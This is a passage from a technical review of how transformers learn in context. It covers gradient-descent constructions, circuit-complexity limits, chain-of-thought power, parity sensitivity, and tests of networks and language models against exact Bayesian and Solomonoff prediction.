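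Even when gradient descent succeeds, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of possible hypotheses, while a Bayesian learner's total log loss grows at most logarithmically. Doubling the number of equally likely hypotheses adds at most one bit to the Bayesian's loss. If the hypotheses are orthogonal, it also halves the bound on the squared signal in the gradient, so a learner that relies on average gradients may need twice as many examples. Gradient descent also depends on correlations between the target and functions that the network can already nearly compute, whereas the Bayesian bound doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are related.

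Gradient descent is universal only in the sense that Abbe and Sandon prove, with one example per step, sufficient precision and starting weights that encode a learning algorithm. They expect ordinary networks to fail on other problems that have simple algorithms, such as deciding whether certain random graphs are connected, or checking sums written in digits whose meanings the network has to learn. These are predictions, because their proof does not cover every version of the problems.

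## What a fixed network architecture can compute

Learning algorithms repeat an update many times, and each update starts from the result of the one before. Q-learning changes one entry of its table at every step, and gradient descent may need thousands of steps. A transformer with frozen weights has to fit these updates into its forward pass, which has the same number of layers for ten examples as for ten thousand. LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps.

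A network with a fixed architecture can fail at a task because no weights compute the required function at every input length, or because suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them. Training may also find weights that work only at the input lengths in the training data, which is a failure of length generalisation.

### One gradient step per layer

In an attention layer, each position computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from its content. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. A standard transformer uses the softmax function to turn these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each position then adds the weighted sum of the values to its own content. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights.

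Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show that one linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on examples in its input. Suppose the input holds the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at x = 3. For the model y = w·x and a step size of 0.1, a gradient step on the squared error is

w ← w + 0.1 · Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ.

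Starting from w = 0, the sum is 2·1 + 4·2 = 10, so w becomes 1. The remaining errors are 1 and 2, so the next sum is 5 and w becomes 1.5.

The layer changes the targets because it doesn't store w. Each example supplies xᵢ as its key and −0.1·yᵢ as its value, and each position uses its own x as the query. Every position therefore subtracts 0.1·(Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x from its target, where the sum covers only the two examples. The first layer turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the new targets are the errors that w = 1 leaves. The question starts as (3, 0) and becomes (3, −3). Reversing the sign of its second entry gives the prediction 3.

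| Layers | Remaining targets | Implied w | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the error, so ten layers bring w to within about 0.002 of the right value. The least-squares formula, Σxy/Σx² = 10/5, gives 2 directly.

How fast the error shrinks depends on the data, because each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1·Σx². With inputs of 0.1 and 0.2, this factor is 0.995, and 32 layers remove only 15% of the error. With inputs of 3 and 4, the factor is −1.5, and the estimates move further from the answer at every layer. An explicit program could adjust the step size or continue until the error was small enough, but in this construction the weights fix both the step size and the number of steps before the data arrive.

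Training finds this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten input variables and ten examples each. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the construction. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on data of this kind, the best possible single layer of linear attention performs one gradient step. When von Oswald and colleagues applied their trained layer repeatedly, its predictions diverged, because training had tuned the step size for a single step. When they scaled each update to 75% of its size, the loss fell steadily for 50 steps.

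Trained networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Besides updating the targets, each layer shrank the inputs most in the directions where they varied most, so a single step size worked better across all directions.

An ordinary transformer needs more depth to do the same work because text usually puts an input and its answer in separate tokens, which the network has to combine before it can compute a gradient. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a two-layer network trained on separate tokens matched one gradient step. A single softmax layer with one attention head didn't match a gradient step, although two heads can approximate linear attention by subtracting one head's output from the other's. The experiments used small networks on noise-free problems, and the researchers expect gradient descent to explain only part of how language models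 learn in context.

### The running product of permutations

An approximate answer is often good enough in regression, but other tasks need an exact result that depends on every step. In state tracking, the input describes a series of changes and the answer is the resulting state. For example, suppose five numbered cups stand in a row, and the task is to give their final arrangement after n shuffles, each listed in the input as a permutation of the five positions. A simple program can solve this by storing the current arrangement, one of 120, and updating it n times. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies transformers on this problem because any other state-tracking task in the same complexity class can be converted into it.

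A parallel computer can combine n shuffles in fewer than n steps. It can combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, while the number of layers in a transformer is fixed.

Theorists use circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops, to make precise what a fixed architecture can compute. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys such results and argues that circuits suit transformers because attention layers behave like a fixed number of parallel stages. Three classes of circuits matter here, and in all of them the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length.

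| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Constant | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | Constant | The same, plus gates that output the majority of their inputs |
| NC¹ | Grows as log n | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs |

Every problem in AC⁰ is also in TC⁰, and every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Parity is in TC⁰ but provably not in AC⁰. Nobody has proved that NC¹ contains a problem outside TC⁰.

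Which problems a transformer can solve depends on how precisely it stores numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it rounds every number to a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits grows as the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC⁰, according to earlier work that *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on. That is enough bits to number every position in the input, since ten bits can label about a thousand positions and twenty bits about a million.

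No constant-depth transformer with fixed precision can track the five cups through sequences of every length. This can be proved using parity. Let each 1 in a string of bits swap the first two cups, and let each 0 leave them alone. The two cups end up swapped exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so a network that could track the cups could also compute parity, which no AC⁰ circuit can do.

With logarithmic precision, the same claim rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most theorists believe. David Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into a running product of permutations of five items, the smallest number for which this works. If a transformer could track five cups at every length, the two classes would therefore be the same.

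Both limits concern a single network that must handle inputs of any length. They leave open whether a network with a few layers for each of the ten rounds could handle every list of up to a thousand shuffles. If a deep transformer fails on lists of fifty, the theorems don't explain the failure, which may come from training.

### What a chain of thought adds

When a language model writes a chain of thought, it runs a forward pass for every token. The text serves as memory, and the number of successive stages grows with the text's length. To track the cups, a model can write down the arrangement after every shuffle. Each arrangement then depends only on the previous one and the latest shuffle, so a lookup table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries is enough to find it.

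Merrill and Sabharwal work out how a transformer's power depends on the length of its chain of thought.

| Steps for n input tokens | If n = 1,000 | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Only problems that a program can solve with logarithmic memory |
| About n | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the five cups |
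| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another |
| Any polynomial in n | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

A chain of thought whose length grows logarithmically with the input may add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem on which it helps, and Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with fixed precision stays within AC⁰ even with such a chain. A chain whose length grows linearly lets a transformer solve the five-cup problem. This is a proven gain for transformers with fixed precision, but with logarithmic precision it is a gain only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

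For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. A transformer could therefore run any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, by writing out enough intermediate steps. Their proof uses an idealised form of attention in which each head spreads its weight equally over the positions it selects. It also slightly changes layer normalisation and stops each position from attending to itself. The computation required is a further obstacle, because a chain of a million tokens needs a million forward passes. Li and colleagues prove a related theorem that T steps can reproduce any circuit with T gates, but their network grows slightly with input length, so no single set of weights covers all lengths.

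Li and colleagues also trained transformers on modular addition and on three tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial: composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit. Even shallow networks solved the three serial tasks with a chain of thought, but without one, networks needed many layers or failed altogether. The benefit appeared where the theory predicts it, but results at particular lengths cannot show whether a network failed because no suitable weights exist or because training did not find them.

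### The Chomsky hierarchy experiments

Before circuit classes became the usual way to describe what transformers can compute, researchers often used the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks tasks by the kind of memory they need. Tasks at the lowest level need only a fixed number of states. Tasks at the next level also need a stack, which stores symbols but gives access only to the top one. The third level requires a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere, with a length limited by the input, and the top level requires a Turing machine, whose tape is unlimited.

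In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from the three lower levels of the hierarchy. They compared transformers with four designs that read one symbol at a time and carry an internal state forward. These were a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM (a recurrent network whose gates help it keep information for longer), an RNN with an added stack, and an RNN with an added tape. The training sequences had 1 to 40 symbols and the test sequences 41 to 500. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent for the best of ten random starts and the best settings. Delétang and colleagues counted 90% or more as success.

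| Task and the memory it needs | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (fixed states) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string (stack) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string (tape) | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Multiply binary numbers (tape) | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sort symbols (tape) | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |
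| Tasks solved out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 |

Guessing scores 20% on the sorting task and 50% on the other four. The three recurrent designs without gates largely followed the hierarchy. The plain RNN solved all four tasks that need only a fixed set of states, the stack added three more, and the tape another four. On string reversal, the stack network pushed the symbols onto the stack and popped them off in reverse order, which is the textbook algorithm.

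Transformers failed on parity, at the lowest level of the scale, but succeeded at sorting, two levels higher. Sorting a sequence drawn from a small set of symbols requires only a count of each symbol, and attention can add up contributions from all positions at once. Their only other success was on a task that depends on just the first and last symbols.

Many of the transformer's failures were failures of length generalisation. A network could fit the training data perfectly and still do badly on longer sequences. Delétang and colleagues suspect the position encodings, the numbers that mark where each symbol is in the sequence, because positions beyond 40 produce values absent from training. On string reversal, the activity in the first layer looked normal at length 50 but very different at length 150. None of the five position encodings they tried solved the problem. Grau-Moya and colleagues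 trained LSTMs on the kind of random source that context tree weighting predicts optimally, and these networks also kept working at four times their training length.

In the main experiments, the networks produced the whole answer without reading back their own output, so the results don't apply to language models that use a chain of thought. Delétang and colleagues also caution that suitable weights may exist even when a network fails their tests.

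### Recurrent designs that can track state

A recurrent network goes through one stage of computation per symbol, so its effective depth grows with the length of the input. But it trains slowly because it can't process all the positions of a sequence at once. As a compromise, state-space models carry a state from symbol to symbol but update it by a linear rule, which lets a computer combine many updates in parallel.

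This convenience can make them lose the advantage of recurrence. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that TC⁰ circuits can simulate the state-space models it analyses. Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, these models, like transformers without a chain of thought, can't track five cups in sequences of every length.

Many state-space models update their state by multiplying each number in it by its own factor, which can depend on the current symbol. Allowing negative factors lets such a model compute parity. It can start with a state of 1, multiply it by −1 for every 1 in the input, and leave it unchanged for every 0, so that the sign of the state gives the answer. A model whose factors must lie between 0 and 1 can't use this method.

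Tracking the five cups requires a larger change, because separate factors give the same product in any order, while the order of the shuffles matters. If the model can instead multiply its state by a full matrix chosen for each symbol, it can represent every shuffle by a 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s that reorders the entries of the state. One matrix multiplication per shuffle then tracks the arrangement exactly. Full matrices need much more computation when the state is large. With 1,000 numbers in the state, a full matrix takes a million multiplications per symbol, compared with 1,000 for separate factors. Both changes only allow the model to express the function, and training still has to find the right factors or matrices.

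### Why transformers struggle to learn sensitive functions

The TC⁰ limit can't explain the transformer's failure on parity, because parity is in TC⁰. Whether a transformer can express parity depends on how its attention works. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that a transformer of constant depth can't compute parity if each attention head reads only one position at a time. Softmax attention removes this limit. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity using layer normalisation, but they couldn't find such a solution by gradient descent.

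Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this gap through average sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change a function's output. For n-bit inputs, average sensitivity grows roughly as √n for majority and equals n for parity.

In a transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one of n bits changes the result at any other position by an amount that shrinks as 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to turn this change into the opposite answer. Layer normalisation makes that possible because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which magnifies vectors whose entries are nearly equal. But it also magnifies small errors in the weights.

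Hahn and Rofin prove a lower bound on the resulting fragility. If a transformer's answers are always −1 or 1 and its weights are shifted by a small random amount, then on long inputs the average squared change in its output is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that becomes negligible for wide networks. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. This holds for arbitrarily small shifts if the inputs are long enough. For majority, √n/n goes to zero, so the theorem doesn't predict this fragility.

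Weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very steep and narrow dip in the loss. The theorem also links the failure to find these weights to the failure to generalise to longer inputs. Even if some exact setting of the weights computes parity at every length, training will normally end at a slightly different setting. The resulting network may still compute parity at the training lengths, but it fails once the inputs are long enough.

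Experiments by Hahn and Rofin support this account. They trained transformers on parity, majority and two simpler functions at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each function and length. For parity, the dip became steadily steeper as length increased. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude less steep and hardly changed with length. In runs that learned parity on 25 bits, the loss fell to zero just as the steepness rose sharply. Gradient descent can therefore find parity on short inputs, but they discarded runs that didn't converge, so these measurements don't show how often it fails.

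The same bias affects what transformers infer from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones and corresponded to flatter minima of the loss. This is consistent with random networks, which also tend to have low sensitivity. The bias helps when the target function has low sensitivity and hurts otherwise.

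The theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long inputs, but not how training proceeds. It covers only encoders, which are transformers in which every position can read every other. In most language models, each position can read only itself and earlier ones. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this work and links functions that multiply more input bits together to larger weights and sharper curvature.

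A chain of thought removes the difficulty for parity. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the input is, and in their experiments the minimum stayed flat even at lengths of around 300. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that a chain of thought therefore helps even on problems within TC⁰. The network must still find the next unread bit at every step, and it may fail to do so at positions beyond those it saw in training.

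## How closely trained networks and language models match ideal Bayesian prediction

Despite these limits on what networks can compute and learn, a trained network may predict almost as well as possible on data like its training data. Researchers can check this by training networks on many small tasks for which they can calculate the exact Bayesian predictions.

### The optimum of meta-training

Suppose the meta-training tasks are two equally common kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Half of all training sequences begin with heads, so the best first prediction is 0.5. Of the sequences that begin with heads, 90% come from the first kind of coin, so the second toss is also heads in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A network only has to match this frequency in its training data to predict 0.82 after one head, which is also what a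 Bayesian would predict after updating on the first toss.

Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out the general argument in 2019. Let ψ(τ) be the frequency with which training draws task τ. A training sequence x then occurs with probability

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) · p(x | τ), summed over the tasks τ,

which is the Bayesian mixture over the tasks with ψ as the prior. The expected log-loss of any predictor π on these sequences is

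E[−log₂ π(x)] = H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖π).

H(ξ), the entropy of the data, is the loss of the mixture ξ. KL(ξ‖π), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using π in place of ξ. This extra loss is never negative and is zero only if π gives every sequence the same probability as ξ, so the mixture is the only predictor with the lowest possible loss.

A real network reaches this optimum only if some setting of its weights represents the mixture and training finds that setting. The match also holds only for test data from the training distribution. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* calls the remaining difference the amortisation gap, defined as the divergence between the mixture's and the network's next predictions after a given context. If, after one head, the network gives another head a probability of 0.80 and the mixture gives it 0.82, the gap is about 0.002 bits.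 The review attributes the gap to limited capacity, limited training data and imperfect optimisation.

Limited data cause a problem that better optimisation would make worse. As Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, the predictor with the lowest loss on a fixed set of training sequences reproduces the frequencies in that set. Their training runs used 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. If these had all come from a fair coin, there would be about a 94% chance that 30 new tosses matched the start of no training sequence, and the memorised frequencies would then give no prediction. A useful network has to generalise beyond its sample, and how it does so depends on its inductive bias.

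Even the exact mixture can predict badly on a task that was not in training. On a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the mixture over the two coins soon puts nearly all its weight on the 90% coin. It then loses about 1.42 bits per toss, compared with one bit for always predicting 50%. A network trained on the two coins might do better or worse, because training rarely produces such sequences and the theorem puts no useful limit on the network's predictions for them.

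### Tests against exact solutions

Mikulik and colleagues (2020) ran an early test with LSTMs trained on coin flips. The networks' predictions on new sequences matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor. The researchers could also map the networks' internal states onto the states of that predictor, which essentially count heads and tails. The LSTMs had learned to keep the same information in their activations while their weights stayed fixed.

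A harder test uses a coin whose bias changes at unannounced moments. Suppose 90 of the first 100 tosses are heads and the next ten are all tails. Applied to all 110 tosses, the two-counter formula gives a probability of 0.82 that the next toss is heads. If the bias changed after toss 100, only the last ten tosses are relevant, and the formula gives 0.05. An exact Bayesian predictor has to weigh every possible set of switching points along with the bias in each segment.

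Genewein and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on sequences of coin tosses in which the coin's bias switches at unknown points. In one version, the switching points came from a hierarchical division of the sequence into segments, for which the partition tree weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture. The networks came close to the algorithm's total loss over 256 tosses, and their predictions changed quickly after a switch. Like the algorithm, they were suboptimal on sequences with a different distribution of switching points. This is good evidence that they had learned the particular prior in their training data rather than a general method for detecting changes.

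Grau-Moya and colleagues then studied sources that context tree weighting predicts optimally, with a memory of up to 24 bits. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes and tested them on 6,000 sequences of 256 bits. Larger networks did better. The largest transformer, with only six layers, matched context tree weighting in total regret, and the largest LSTM came close. On a sample sequence, the transformer's predictions were almost identical to the exact ones.

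But most of these sources are simple. Half of the sampled sources are a single coin, and about 70% of the trees depend on at most the previous two bits. The networks did about equally well at every tree depth, but they had the most difficulty with contexts of medium length, and contexts of 11 bits or more were too rare to give reliable figures. The result therefore establishes a match on average under this prior, but is weaker evidence about sources with long memories.

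When the test sequences were 1,024 bits long, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions deteriorated very rapidly after bit 256, and their regret was often ten times that of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. The exact algorithm still works at this length because it applies the same update to bit 1,000 as to bit 10. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that the transformers' position encodings may be the cause, as Delétang and colleagues did for the Chomsky hierarchy tasks. A transformer can thus match a Bayesian algorithm at every length it trained on without having learned a procedure that works on longer sequences.

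Amortisation also works for some calculations much longer than counting. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluates positions, using about 530 million positions from ten million games. Stockfish searches possible continuations, whereas the transformer evaluates a position in one forward pass. The transformer played strongly and solved difficult puzzles not in its training data, so it can't have memorised their answers. But even the largest version, with 270 million weights, did not fully match Stockfish.

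### Training on random programs

Each of the exact predictors above covers a restricted class of sources. If the training sequences instead come from random programs, the mixture over tasks is Solomonoff's prior M. M cannot be computed, but running a universal machine on random bits produces samples from it. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on such samples to approximate prediction with M.

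In practice they sampled from the truncated prior described earlier. Their programs ran for at most 1,000 steps, used 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. When a program stopped printing early, they counted the network's loss only up to the last real symbol, so that the network learned a version of the prior whose probabilities sum to one. They prove that a network trained this way would converge to M as the limits and the amount of data grow, if the network could represent the result and training could find it. They call both assumptions unrealistic.

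The programming language BrainPhoque has seven basic instructions. These move a pointer left or right along the memory cells, add or subtract one at the current cell, open or close a loop, and print the cell's value. For example, the program +[.] sets a cell to 1 and prints it forever. The computer generates each program while running it, choosing each new instruction only when the program reaches it, which avoids generating code that never runs.

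Only about one in 5,000 random programs produced an output without an obvious regular pattern, which would be about 13,000 of the 64 million training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore collected these programs and fitted a simple model to them that chooses each instruction based on the previous two. This model almost never generates a plus followed by a minus, since the two cancel out. It raised the share of sequences without an obvious pattern from about 0.02% to 2.5%, the 137-fold gain mentioned earlier.

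The prior provably stays universal after such a change if the new distribution is computable, gives every finite program some probability, and gives program beginnings a probability that shrinks to zero as they get longer. The proof relies on a computer's ability to convert fair coin tosses into instructions drawn from the new distribution, and to convert those instructions back into coin tosses. Building this conversion into the universal machine produces another universal machine that takes fair coin tosses as input, so changing the distribution over programs is equivalent to changing the machine.

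The new weights must also form a proper probability distribution. Weighting each program by 4^(−ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), for example, would produce a predictor that infinitely often gives the outcome of the next fair coin toss a probability below 1/3. The theorem concerns the ideal prior, and Grau-Moya and colleagues had trained their networks on the original, mostly dull sequences. They expected the new data to improve their results, or at least not harm them.

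Larger networks had lower loss on the program outputs, and loss rose with the length of the program that generated the sequence. Both findings fit the theory, but no exact predictor was available for comparison, so the researchers calculated an upper bound on Solomonoff's loss. They took the program behind each output, removed instructions that had no effect, and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. For the program +[.], this gives about 11.2 bits.

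All the networks beat this bound, but so would Solomonoff's predictor, because the bound counts only one program for each output. The programs >+[.] and +.[.] also print an endless row of 1s, and M adds up the probabilities of all such programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the bound loose. Beating it shows that the networks learned a great deal about the sequences, but not how close they came to M.

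Limited depth is one reason to expect transformers to fall short of ideal Bayesian prediction. A program can take 1,000 steps, but the largest transformer had six layers. The researchers note that a straightforward approximation would need as many layers as the programs have steps. The transformer could therefore match a 1,000-step program only by finding a shortcut, and the circuit results in the previous section suggest that some long calculations have no shortcut.

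They also tested whether networks trained on program outputs could predict other data. Transformers gained a little accuracy on the 15 tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy, and LSTMs gained the most on the variable-memory sources. These gains were measured against uniform guessing, a low standard, and neither test came close to showing universal prediction. Networks trained directly on the 15 tasks did much better, and the largest transformer did best at the training length.

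In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) generated sequences using LSTMs with random weights instead of random programs. He fed some of the output into further random LSTMs to create more complicated structure. He then trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long, and tested them on other data without further training.

A theorem motivates passing the data through random LSTMs repeatedly. Random weights have some positive probability p of producing an LSTM that carries out one step of a universal machine, so n random LSTMs in sequence can imitate n steps. For a given n, the resulting distribution gives every output at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the n-step machine gives it, but that fraction shrinks as pⁿ. If p were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a thousand steps would add 100,000 bits to the regret bound. Bloem acknowledges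 that the fraction goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem does not show that the distribution of his data reaches Solomonoff's prior.

He compared the transformers with Markov models, which predict each character from the previous few. He fitted the Markov models to the same 512 characters given to the transformer and chose the best context length, from zero to five characters, for each dataset. The transformers predicted worse than the Markov models on most of the artificial datasets. One of these is a series of blocks, each with six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. This pattern has a very short program, but the transformers did not solve it. They did substantially better than the Markov models on Wikipedia text, a German book and computer code, and their predictions there improved with size.

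This combination is odd for a universal predictor, which should predict the short artificial patterns easily. It suggests that random LSTMs are biased towards some regularities that are common in real text over others that are just as simple to program. Bloem raises a similar possibility when discussing why his LSTMs made better training data than the BrainPhoque machine, although he notes that the LSTMs also perform more computation in the same time. He calls his use of "universal" a slight overstatement.

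The pretraining also sped up later training. When Bloem trained a pretrained transformer further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it reached a good loss about a million examples sooner than a transformer that started from random weights. The two ended at similar losses, and the pretrained one kept much of its ability on other data. This comparison doesn't count the 20 million artificial sequences used for pretraining, which is worthwhile only if many later tasks use the same pretrained model.

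### The claim about language models

Language models train on human text, which is far more useful to people than the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that one could see the success of in-context learning as a sign that these models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* argues similarly that a vast and varied collection of text, code and mathematics resembles a heavily biased universal distribution. The review accepts that the gap is still large and will never be zero.

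In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Their proof starts from arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor. If the predictor gives a text the probability P, the code for the text is about log₂(1/P) bits long. They construct programs that each contain this code, the number of tokens to decode and a random seed. Each program uses the language model to recover the text from the code, then uses the seed to generate a continuation.

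They define M̄(x) as the sum of 2^(−length) over these programs, one for each seed. Since Solomonoff's sum includes every program whose output begins with x, M̄(x) cannot exceed M(x). Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the code and raises M̄(x) towards M(x). To predict the next token, they divide M̄ of the extended text by M̄ of the text so far. For long texts, the result is approximately

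t² / (4(t + 1)²) · P(next token | text so far),

where t is the number of tokens so far. The factor in front of P is the same for every possible next token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is the language model's own prediction.

The programs in this argument are short only because they do not include the model's weights. The theory allows any universal machine, and Wan and Mei use one with the trained model built in. But the invariance theorem then adds a constant for translating to an ordinary machine, and the translator has to contain the weights or a recipe for producing them. Stored at 16 bits each, seven billion weights take up 112 billion bits. A constant of that size makes the usual bounds uninformative for any text that fits into a context window.

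The proof also substitutes M̄ for M in the formula for prediction without showing that the two are close. It shows only that M̄ is a lower bound on M that rises as the model improves, and the ratio of two lower bounds can be far from the true ratio. Suppose M(x) is 0.1, and x followed by 1 has probability 0.09 while x followed by 0 has probability 0.01. Solomonoff's predictor then gives the next bit a 90% chance of being 1. Lower bounds of 0.01 for x, 0.001 for x followed by 1, and 0.009 for x followed by 0 would put that chance at 10%.

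The algebra also does not depend on how good the model is. Arithmetic coding works with any predictor, so the same steps would make even a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability an "approximation" of Solomonoff induction. Legg's construction rules out a general equivalence between language models and Solomonoff induction, because a program that runs the language model and outputs the opposite of each prediction would make the model wrong at every step, while Solomonoff's predictor would make only finitely many mistakes.

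Wan and Mei acknowledge that practical models differ from the ideal because of finite capacity and imperfect optimisation. They use the convergence theorem for M to explain in-context learning and the benefits of larger models, but the theorem applies to a language model only if M̄ has the same convergence guarantee, and they have not proved that it does.

Their experiment tests a recommendation they draw from the theory, that the best examples to put in a prompt are surprising ones, meaning those whose correct labels the model gives low probability. They used ten examples per prompt and compared surprising examples with ones whose correct labels the model gave high probability. The surprising examples gave higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of four models and three text-classification tasks. The gains ranged from 0.1 to more than 13 percentage points, and the largest came when a three-billion-parameter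 model sorted spam from ordinary messages. The advice may be useful, but many other theories of learning also predict that a learner gains little from examples it already gets right. The experiment also didn't compare the surprising examples with randomly chosen ones.

### Language models on unfamiliar data

A more direct test is to measure how well a language model predicts sequences generated by random programs. In a one-week project, a theoretical computer scientist tested GPT-2 models of several sizes, all trained on ordinary text, on 10,000 binary sequences from a sampler adapted from Grau-Moya and colleagues' code. The models received the bits as 0s and 1s separated by commas, and the experimenter ignored the probability they gave to any other token.

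All the GPT-2 models predicted the bits much better than Markov models fitted to 10,000 other sequences from the same source. A transformer trained on such sequences did best, but not by much. It trained for only 52,000 steps, about a tenth as many as Grau-Moya and colleagues used, so training on this data can probably produce better predictions than this transformer made. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they seemed slightly better on long sequences.

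The claim about Solomonoff induction would have looked very weak if GPT-2 had done no better than a Markov model. GPT-2 did do better, but this result is harder to interpret because most random programs print repetitive output, and a model can predict much of that by finding an earlier occurrence of the last few symbols and copying what followed. A language model would learn to copy from ordinary text. Performance also did not improve steadily with model size, which fits poorly with the idea that larger language models approximate a universal predictor more closely, unless their stronger bias toward ordinary text makes their predictions worse on such short sequences.

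Compression tests prediction at a larger scale, because a model's total log-loss on a file is almost exactly the file's compressed size when the model is used to compress it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reviews an experiment by Delétang and colleagues with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on text. It compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. The weights did not change during the test, so the model must have learned the regularities of images and sound from its context, helped by whatever it had learned from text that was useful for this.

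As with Wan and Mei's proof, the result depends on whether the weights count. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up one gigabyte, so PNG would do far better if the model had to be sent with the compressed file. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues (2025) found that transformers with up to 20 million weights can beat standard compressors even when their weights count towards the total, but only on the kinds of data they had trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data appears somewhere between 20 million weights and several billion, and the amount and variety of training data may matter as much as size.

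### Bayesian consistency

Nobody can compute the exact mixture for internet text, but researchers can test whether a language model's predictions have properties that Bayesian predictions must have. Falck and colleagues (2024) tested one called the martingale property, which applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. Under this property, a Bayesian cannot expect to change a prediction in a particular direction.

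The two-counter formula illustrates the property. After three heads in four tosses, it gives heads a probability of 0.7. Another head would raise this to 0.75, and a tail would lower it to about 0.583. The probability-weighted average of these two values is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.583 = 0.7, which equals the current prediction. If the average were 0.65, the predictor's own probabilities would imply, before any new evidence, that its probability of heads would fall on average after the next toss.

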